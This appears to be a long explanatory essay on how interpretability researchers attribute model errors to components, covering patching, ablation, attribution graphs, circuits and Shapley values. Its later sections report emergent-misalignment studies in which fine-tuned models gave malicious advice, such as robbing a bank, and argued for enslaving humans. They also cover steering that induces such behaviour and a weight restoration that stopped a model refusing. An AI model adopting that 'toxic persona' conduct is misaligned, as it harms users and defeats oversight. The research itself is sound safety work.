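| Either head is enough | The error remains | The error appears |

The first row shows a conjunctive structure, in which both heads are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. The second shows a disjunctive structure, in which either head is sufficient, so neither is necessary. A researcher who tested only for necessity would find both heads in the conjunctive structure but neither in the disjunctive one, just as the "but for" test missed both misprinted leaflets. Heimersheim and Nanda analyze the same two structures and conclude that neither direction of patching can substitute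 for the other.

Components usually add to a score instead of acting like switches. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a result for an idealised network in which these contributions simply add up. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions in the two runs, while ablating it changes the score by its whole contribution in one run, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

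In an invented example, a model writes "5 mg" when a score is positive and "50 mg" when it is negative. Two components contribute 3 each in the good run, which total 6, and −1 each in the failing run, which total −2. If we copy either component's value from the good run into the failing run, the total becomes 3 − 1 = 2 and the model gives the right dose, 5 mg. If we instead ablate either component by setting its contribution to zero, the total is −1 and the dose is still wrong.

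The first component was necessary for the error if the alternative is its value from the good run, but not if the alternative is zero. Khemais says that patching overstates importance in cases like this and ablation understates it. On Schaffer's view of causation, neither result is mistaken, because the two experiments have different contrasts.

Patching can also pick out a component that only passes on a result. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If we copy only the neuron's value into a run on random words, the model predicts "Prize" again, because that value reflects the earlier steps. Copying only the head's output has no effect. A late component can therefore pass a sufficiency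 test even if everything that went wrong happened earlier.

### The indirect effect of a harmful prompt

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) used patching to look for the causes of harmful outputs in six small open models. They took harmful requests from a standard dataset and paired each with a harmless one that differed by a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with one for a tutorial on making a book. They ran both prompts, then ran the harmful one again with one component's activations copied from the harmless run.

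Their measure is the indirect effect, meaning the part of the prompt's effect on the output that passes through a given component. If P_hf and P_hl are the model's next-token probabilities on the harmful and harmless prompts, and P\*_hf(M) are those on the harmful prompt after patching component M, then

IE(M) = |P_hf − P_hl| − |P\*_hf(M) − P_hl|.

Each pair of bars stands for the distance between two predictions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all tokens. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with no token in common. A positive effect means the patch moved the model's prediction closer to the one it makes on the harmless prompt.

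Suppose the only possible first words are "Sorry" and "Sure". The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the bomb prompt, and 0.1 and 0.9 on the book prompt. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If patching a component changes the bomb probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance falls to 1.0, so the component's indirect effect is 0.4.

Ganguli and Moraffah found positive effects mainly in late layers, though the very last layer had a negative effect. Within the late layers, the effects came from the MLP blocks and reached about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.15 in the two Qwen2.5-7B models and 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only 0.01 in the plain version of that Llama model. Most attention blocks had effects near zero. The researchers concluded that harmful content arises late in the network, primarily from failures in MLP blocks.

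The contrast doesn't support that conclusion very well. In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", the patch with the positive effect made the model less likely to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, so the component was contributing to the refusal rather than causing harmful content. A positive effect might also come from a component that only responds to the topic, since prompts about bombs and books lead to different words. Comparing a run in which the model complies with a harmful request to one in which it refuses the same request would show more directly why it complies. When the researchers examined the bomb and book prompts closely, patching layer 22 had an effect of 0.26 and changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", neither of which looks like a refusal or the start of a tutorial.

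The results for whole layers are also hard to reconcile with the method as described. In a transformer, each layer works only from the output of the layer below. If the researchers had replaced a layer's entire output, the rest of the run would have matched the harmless run exactly, and every layer would have had the largest possible effect. They report effects near zero in the middle layers, so they probably replaced only part of the output, or the positions in the two prompts didn't line up.

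Patching small blocks of neurons produced effects on the order of 0.0001, and no layer stood out clearly in most models. We'd expect tiny effects everywhere if many neurons contributed to harmful outputs. The paper instead takes the result as confirmation that a sparse set of neurons controls those outputs, but in that case a few blocks should have had large effects.

### Pushing a model in a chosen direction

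Ganguli and Moraffah also tried to repair the model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations while it writes. They added a pattern associated with harmless prompts at the three layers with the largest effects. The model's defence against harmful requests improved by about 4%, a small gain for what they call a potent defence.

A steering experiment measures how much adding a pattern to a model's activations changes the rate of a behaviour, often with another model judging the outputs. The researcher chooses the pattern's strength, so the resulting activations, unlike the values used in patching, need not match any from a real run. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, for example, used a pattern 0.4 times as large as the typical activation.

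Steering shows that a pattern can control a behaviour, but not that the pattern originally produced it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pattern a control handle. Steering can also work in one direction but not the other. OpenAI found several patterns that made badly behaved models behave well when added, but for many of the most effective ones, subtracting the pattern from the original model did little to make it misbehave.

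### Estimating many effects at once

Patching components individually takes one run each. But components can work together, so a complete account would require patching every combination of them, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*. For n components, that means 2ⁿ runs, or more than a billion for 30 components.

Gradient-based attribution is a cheaper alternative. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a component's value, or how much the output would change if the value changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components. The estimated effect of a component is then

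(actual value − baseline value) × gradient.

This calculation predicts what replacing a component's value would do, without actually replacing it. It assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the baseline, which may be false. Suppose a model's confidence in "50" equals a component's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. If the value is 3, setting it to 0 would lower the confidence from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is (3 − 0) × 0 = 0, and the method misses the cause.

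A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the actual value. In this example the slope is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. Integrated gradients takes more passes, but far fewer than testing every component. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* recommends a gradient method mainly for generating hypotheses that researchers then test more rigorously.

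In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had also started to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoders typically have about 2 million features.

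They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely each answer would become if the feature's activation were set to its average over many prompts. The feature's score was the estimate for the misaligned answer minus the estimate for the acceptable one. A feature had to be active to score highly, so one that would have encouraged the misaligned answer but was inactive would score low, much as the dose table that the chatbot never opened didn't cause the error.

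The researchers then suppressed the 100 highest-scoring features in the misaligned model and activated them in a separate, well-behaved one. Many changed the rate of misaligned answers more than random features typically did. The researchers also tried the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models, and fewer of those had this effect. The first set concerns why the misaligned model gave a bad answer when it could have given a good one, while the second concerns how that model differs from another.

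The researchers repeated the experiment with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and the same feature ranked first. They called it the "provocative" feature because it was associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

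The 53% and 40% come from activating the feature in the well-behaved model, so they show that it can produce such answers there. Dupre la Tour and Mossing head this result "A 'provocative' feature causes both phenomena", but the claim that the feature produced those answers in the misaligned models depends on the gradient estimate and the suppression tests. Many of the top features passed those tests, but the researchers give no figure for this one. The evidence is still better than a gradient score alone, because the steering results could have contradicted the scores but mostly agreed with them.

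### Why this token and not that one?

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested whether attribution helps with ordinary mistakes. They collected 926 failures by two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on benchmarks for following instructions, using software tools, mathematics and programming. For each failure they did the following:

1. They found the first token at which the answer left a correct path. Four language models proposed candidates and people checked them.
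2. They chose a contrast token, usually the model's highest-ranked alternative that would have put the answer back on a correct path.
3. They kept the case only if the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher, so that the model clearly preferred it.
4. They divided the logit difference among the tokens of the input and drew a heatmap of the shares.
5. If the heatmap gave no clue, they built an attribution graph. Its nodes are the network's internal states at each layer and position, and its edges estimate how much of the logit difference passes from one state to another.

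Only about a fifth of the failures passed the first three steps. The share was 41% in mathematics and 17% to 21% on the other benchmarks. The most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable contrast token, which ruled out about two-thirds of the instruction-following and tool-use failures. In many real failures, then, no single token would have corrected the answer, so there is no suitable alternative to name when asking "why this token and not that one?"

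Among the remaining cases, the heatmap by itself was enough to find a plausible reason for most failures outside mathematics. In one, the user wanted a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the smaller model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instructions did not count against writing a comma in the smaller model, but it clearly did in the larger one.

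Mathematical errors were harder to explain. After "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4", a model wrote "0" instead of "1" as the next digit. Neither the heatmap nor the graph explained why, and Tan and colleagues suspect they would have to trace the calculation through individual neurons to find out.

People judged whether a heatmap was informative, and they didn't always agree. On programming failures, two annotators initially agreed in only 47% of cases. After they discussed the categories, they agreed on 88% of a further set. A more objective check was to hide the highest-scoring input tokens and see whether the model still preferred the wrong output token. In all 60 cases tested, hiding enough of them changed the model's first choice, though not necessarily to the correct token. This took 1.7 hidden tokens on average, compared with 3.7 for a simple gradient method, which failed in a few cases.

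The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token, as with "commas". This is an omission, so it raises the same problem as the unwatered houseplant. Many words in a prompt have almost no influence on a given token, and the scores don't show which of them should have had more. An annotator singles out "commas" because the user's instruction was supposed to matter. That judgment is easy here, but it would be harder if the prompt contained two conflicting instructions.

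The choice of contrast token affected the results moderately. Tan and colleagues tried three other token pairs for each of 12 failures, and on average about 7.5 of the ten most influential input tokens stayed the same.

Their attribution graphs are also a reason for caution about the harmful-content study. In 23 of these ordinary failures, the largest shifts in influence tended to come in the last six to eight of the network's 28 layers, whatever the mistake was. A late-layer finding may therefore have more to do with how transformers select a token than with harmful content.

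### What a positive result supports

Suppose a researcher patches a head in the pharmacy's model and the error disappears. The result supports a claim such as "On these 200 questions, replacing this head's output with its value from the run with a corrected leaflet cuts the lead of '50' over '5' from 3 to −1." This is a fairly strong claim about causal relevance, but it covers only these prompts, this baseline, this measure and this way of dividing the network.

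How important a component looks depends on the measure. If only two answers are possible, a component that raises the logit difference by 2 can lift an answer's probability from 27% to 73%, or from 0.2% to 1.8%, depending on where it started. Judged by probability, the component looks important in the first case and negligible in the second, though it raised the logit difference by the same amount in both. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this reason, but they warn that a patch that damages the model can also improve the logit difference, by making the model less confident in the wrong answer.

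The result also depends on how the researcher divides the network. Ganguli and Moraffah found noticeable effects from late MLP blocks in some models, but almost none from the small groups of neurons they patched. Arora and colleagues' method can score attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons, learned features or the connections between components, and a researcher has to choose among these before looking for a cause.

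Even a precise measurement may not hold once something else in the network changes. If changing either of two heads alone adds 1 to the score, changing both might add 2, or it might add 5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't distinguish these possibilities. They propose changing the first head and then measuring the second one's effect again. They tried this in GPT-2 small, an old model, on a well-studied pair of heads that help it complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In the median run, the second head's effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size. This is reassuring for that pair, but they call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

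Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, a paper may describe "the circuit" for a behaviour when its experiments show only that one set of components can produce it, and other sets might do so too. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't suggest that the findings themselves are unreliable.

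A researcher needs several kinds of evidence that agree before moving from a positive result to "this component caused the harm". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the components preserves it, and the effect holds on examples the researcher didn't use to find it. It also recommends patching unrelated components as a control. Requiring ablation to destroy the behaviour seems too strict for disjunctive structures, where a researcher would have to ablate the components together.

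Calling the component the root cause requires still more evidence, because a permanent fix has to prevent failures on new prompts without making the model worse at other things. Arora and colleagues tested something like this with refusals. They restored 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning, and the model stopped refusing requests but kept its other abilities. Someone who considered the refusals a fault could reasonably call this a successful repair.

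A successful repair would still not show that the pharmacy should look inside the model. Researchers who patch a head keep the pharmacy's staffing and filters fixed and don't compare repairing the head with changing the leaflet, so they can't rank these options from their experiments. To rank them, someone would have to try each repair on the same questions and count how many wrong doses still reached a customer.

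## Why can sound methods name different causes inside the same model?

Three engineers could examine the pharmacy's model and get different results without any of them making a mistake. Suppose they all use the same failing prompt, corrected leaflet and measure. The first ablates the attention heads one at a time and finds that none matters much. The second looks for a small set of components that can produce "50 mg" without the rest of the network, and finds one. The third repeats that search from a different random starting point and gets a mostly different set.

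### When other components compensate

Ablating a component shows what a network does without it, which may differ from what the component was contributing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this gap in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 facts to complete, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and estimated each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

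For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which usually lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it by less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss. So if an attention layer adds 10 to the logit of "50" and later layers restore 7 when it is ablated, the measured total effect is only 3.

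*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classifies this as pre-emption. The ablated layer is like Suzy's rock, and the layer that takes over is like Billy's. McGrath and colleagues ask which layer is responsible for the output and suggest using Halpern's framework to decide. Halpern's approach lets us hold the later layers at their actual values while removing the earlier one, which is also how we measure the direct effect. By that standard, the ablated layer caused the output and its backup did not. But a developer who wants to prevent the output needs to know the total effect, because the backup will respond to the repair.

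Overdetermination, in which both components are active at once and either alone would be enough, is harder to detect. Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends testing whether a component is sufficient as well as necessary. As of 2024, nobody had clearly shown this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to each other's effects, so removing any one of them has some detectable effect.

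Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. They chose three connections between components and cut them in every combination. The model was still right at least 99.8% of the time with any one connection cut, but only about 31% of the time with any two cut. Someone who tested the connections only one at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered.

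The three connections form a single chain from the input to the output, so cutting the last one should already block most of what the other two contribute through that chain. It's unclear why a second cut does so much more damage. Other parts of the network may be compensating for one cut but not for two.

Layers also counteract each other without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the network's running total, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two contributions point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven families of open models, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution,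 the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

These corrections were more common for numbers, dates and punctuation than for words such as "sustainability". An engineer who finds "50" in the output of one layer of the pharmacy's model should therefore check whether it remains after the next layer. Much of the research on locating causes has used GPT-2, one of the two model families without the effect, so that research may make components look more independent than they are in newer models.

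An explanation can also leave out a component because its influence doesn't reach the output. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she would also have survived without the boulder. The boulder is a cause of her survival under Lewis's chains of dependence, but not under the "but for" test.

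Researchers also have to choose which effect to explain. One earlier study looked for the components that let a small model continue a numbered list, keeping only those that affected the final answer. It found a feature that responded to sequences, but nothing that explained what activated that feature. Mueller reran the search with the feature's own activity as the outcome. Because the effect being explained had changed, the search now found different causes, which were earlier features that detected individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

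### Many circuits for one behaviour

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that can produce a behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled or given uninformative values. They usually report one circuit for each behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

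Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Logic gates can do this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes.

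The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from only two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

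These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The search accepted any circuit that worked, so two circuits could count as different only because one includes a neuron that does nothing useful. But such neurons can't explain why two different algorithms both fit the same network perfectly.

Chen and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 for the task about John and Mary, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the network's total, and shared only 96. Each completed every test sentence correctly with the rest of the network switched off.

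The two circuits don't seem to be independent ways of doing the task. When the researchers removed the first circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly what guessing would achieve, even though more than 90% of the second circuit remained. Yet the second circuit can do the task when it runs alone. Either the few connections the circuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes.

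Some evidence suggests that the shared connections matter. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total and had only 11 in common, but those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues still deny that the model has an essential core. They point out that no single connection is indispensable, and that they could find good circuits without the three most important ones if they treated the two word orders in the test sentences as separate tasks. When they kept the task whole, no search that had to avoid all three reached 80% accuracy. This looks to me like a core with some redundancy.

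Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model that has seen A B C D and then sees A B C again must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency usually helped with the others too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the frequency conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

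Repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. The search removes connections one by one, and when several of them could do the same job, small differences in the examples can determine which ones it keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them.

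Sometimes different circuits do reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split tasks into variants and found a circuit for each. A circuit from one variant also explained the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Even the choice of examples within one variant can matter. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes a way to guarantee stable results, notes that swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit.

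When two of the pharmacy's engineers report different circuits for "copies wrong doses", they should test each circuit on the questions used to find the other. If both circuits work on both sets of questions, the engineers may have found the same mechanism and listed different parts of it. If each circuit works only on its own set, the model may have two faults, such as one for doses in tables and one for doses in sentences, and fixing one would leave the other.

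### Maps that fit any algorithm

To find out what a circuit computes, a researcher has to translate the network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. Suppose an engineer thinks the pharmacy's model first decides whether a leaflet is reliable and then either copies the dose or looks elsewhere. The engineer trains a map that picks out the part of the activations that supposedly stores "reliable" or "unreliable", then copies that part from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the proportion of correct predictions.

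The result depends on how complicated the map is allowed to be. Researchers normally use linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't bend or fold them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map's complexity, and under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.

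They then trained complicated maps on language models with random weights. The maps scored 100% on a task like the one about John and Mary. The untrained network could not have contained the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it. An engineer with a flexible enough map could likewise wrongly conclude that the pharmacy's model checks whether leaflets are reliable.

Limiting researchers to linear maps avoids this problem, and in these experiments the scores of linear maps followed the models' real abilities more closely. But a network may store some information in a way that no linear map can find, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find it useful to test the map on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Its score was low because it had learned a translation for particular names rather than how the model handles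 names in general.

### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the place to repair an error is where an engineer locates its cause. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. For "Paris is located in", they added random noise to the model's representation of "Paris" so that the model could no longer produce the right answer. They then restored the original values a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Separately, they edited the weights in one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer, and repeated this for several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, the edits should have worked best in the layers where restoring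 the values had the largest effect.

The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, where the editing method is normally used, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change.

Tracing may still find the right place. On average, the edits achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The better conclusion is that a developer can often override a fact without editing the place where the model stores it. Card made a similar point about hospitals, where a bedside check can prevent an error whose origins are far away.

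Hase and colleagues also tried edits that resembled tracing more closely, such as making the model give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing results were somewhat related to how well these edits worked, but the choice of layer still mattered much more. Mueller wonders whether redundant causes that ablation misses might partly explain this.

A stricter test of a repair is whether it leaves other tasks unharmed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, passed tests of necessity, but that disabling them harmed other tasks as much as their own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but had few neurons in common across examples of the same task. An engineer could be right that a head is necessary for the wrong dose and still make the chatbot worse at other tasks by removing it.

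Locating a failure is more useful when researchers do it by testing the intended repair. Arora and colleagues chose the weights for their refusal repair by measuring how restoring them affected refusals, and the repair worked about as well as methods that could change every weight. Causal tracing instead measures what restores a correct answer after researchers damage the input, which is a different intervention from rewriting a fact.

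### Dividing the credit

If several components contributed, an investigator might give each a share of the credit instead of choosing one. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate it, we add the components one at a time, record how much the outcome changes with each addition, and average each component's changes over every possible order.

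Suppose two components, A and B, are active, and the outcome is 1 if the error happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the error needs both, whichever is added second contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each component is second in half of the orders, so each averages 1/2. If either is enough to cause the error, whichever is added first contributes 1, and each again averages 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does distinguish the two cases. It is 1 / (N + 1), where N is the number of other changes needed before a component becomes decisive.

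| | The error needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each component | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each component | 1 | 1/2 |
| What happens if we remove one | The error disappears | The error remains |

The Shapley value doesn't show whether correcting one factor would prevent the error, which is what somebody planning a repair most needs to know. In the original pharmacy case, the error needed all four factors, so the misprint gets 1/4. Correcting the leaflet would have prevented the error entirely, but a manager who reads that it was "25% responsible" might think that correcting it would solve only a quarter of the problem. With two misprinted leaflets, either of which was enough to cause the error, each gets 50%, but correcting only one of them would not prevent it.

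The degree of responsibility avoids that mistake, but its values don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't serve as shares. It also can't rank causes that are all necessary, as the pharmacy's four factors showed. N doesn't show which other changes a factor would need to become decisive, or how hard those changes would be. For example, if we treat the model's success as needing any two of Chen and colleagues' three connections, each connection has a responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/3. A component with only one possible substitute would also have a responsibility of 1/2.

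Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because they depend on the outcome for all 2ⁿ combinations of n components. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, but researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Looking for small values of N is more manageable, since there are only 10,296 pairs of heads, but ruling out larger groups soon becomes impractical too.

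Arora and colleagues avoid the combinations by learning a ranking of components. At each step of training, their method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components as they are, and moves the others towards their values from a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. Because k varies, the method learns one ranking that should work for circuits of any size.

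The method leads a public benchmark for locating circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model exactly at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected components favour the right answer much more strongly than the whole model does. This is probably because the ranking puts components that oppose the answer last. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can score higher by exaggerating the model's preference, which is partly why they introduced a second measure. A ranking also can't show whether its top two components are both necessary or could replace each other.

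### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that several explanations can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation of a model needs to predict what the model will do or help someone control it, and it doesn't matter if another explanation does so equally well.

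This standard excludes some bad explanations. The maps used to find an algorithm in untrained networks failed on unfamiliar names, so they would not have predicted much. But there is less evidence that good explanations of a model's internals predict its behaviour in new situations. Huang and colleagues (2025) and others have tried to judge from a model's circuits whether its behaviour will generalise. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to test this. Contestants get a hard mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions, such as ones with different numbers.

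The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Both margins over the 50% expected from guessing are small for a sample this size, and the better method doesn't explain how the model solves anything. These methods are only baselines for contestants to beat, and they leave a lot of room for improvement.

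A successful repair is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, edits worked in layers where tracing had found little, so a successful edit didn't confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer. A developer who only wants to correct one answer may not care, but the repair doesn't prove what the root cause was.

The number of explanations also matters if each one describes only part of what could go wrong. Suppose one of the pharmacy's engineers claims that head A carries the misprinted dose to the answer, and another claims that head B does. Both correctly predict that the chatbot will copy the next 200 misprints. They disagree only about what happens if somebody disables a head. If the error continues when either head is disabled alone but stops when both are, then neither engineer had the whole explanation, and a repair or an alarm that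 covers only head A will let the next wrong dose through.

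## Does the cause lie in the training, in the model or in the situation?

The pharmacy's engineers could settle their dispute about heads A and B and still not know why the model copies doses. Training set both heads' weights, and neither head does any harm when the leaflets are right. An investigator could blame the training, the heads or the leaflet, and can't choose between them by examining the network more closely. Researchers faced the same choice in 2025 and 2026, when they tried to explain malicious advice, a fondness for goblins and resistance to being shut down in real models.

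### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" to describe how fine-tuning on bad examples in one narrow area makes a model misbehave in many others.

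In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same result with bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time and tested them on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. When a copy trained on wrong car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not.

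The comparison between the copies is good evidence that the wrong answers helped cause the failure, because the copies started out identical and trained on the same questions. But it doesn't explain why a model that had learned to give bad advice about cars went on to recommend robbing a bank.

To find out, Wang and colleagues looked for changes in the model's learned features, using a sparse autoencoder:

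1. They recorded how active each feature was on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from those ten features and checked that their behaviour improved.
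4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so OpenAI's researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, subtracting it almost eliminated the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Something besides this feature must have contributed to the second model's behaviour.

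Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the villains, because they are likely to give such answers, and the model takes on their other habits too. Their experiments with reinforcement learning support this. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and contains far less information about how to be malicious than thousands of written answers do. This is easier to explain if the model had already learned to imitate villains. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

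The misalignment took little retraining to remove. About 120 examples of secure code eliminated nearly all of it in the model trained on insecure code, and the same number of training steps on correct health advice left only 0.5%. As with Hase and colleagues' edits, the repair with health advice worked without showing where the fault came from, since a lack of health advice is not a plausible cause of the misalignment. That repair was less complete, because the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

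### Data, feature or pretraining?

Fine-tuning on the wrong answers strengthened the toxic persona feature, which then affected what the model wrote, so the two explanations are compatible. The data explains why this copy misbehaves when a copy trained on correct answers does not, while the feature better explains why learning bad car advice led to advice about robbing banks.

The comparison also has to include enough bad data. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, and with code it took 75%. But the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% were wrong, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment. A developer who compared 5% with none and looked only at behaviour would wrongly conclude that the bad examples had no effect.

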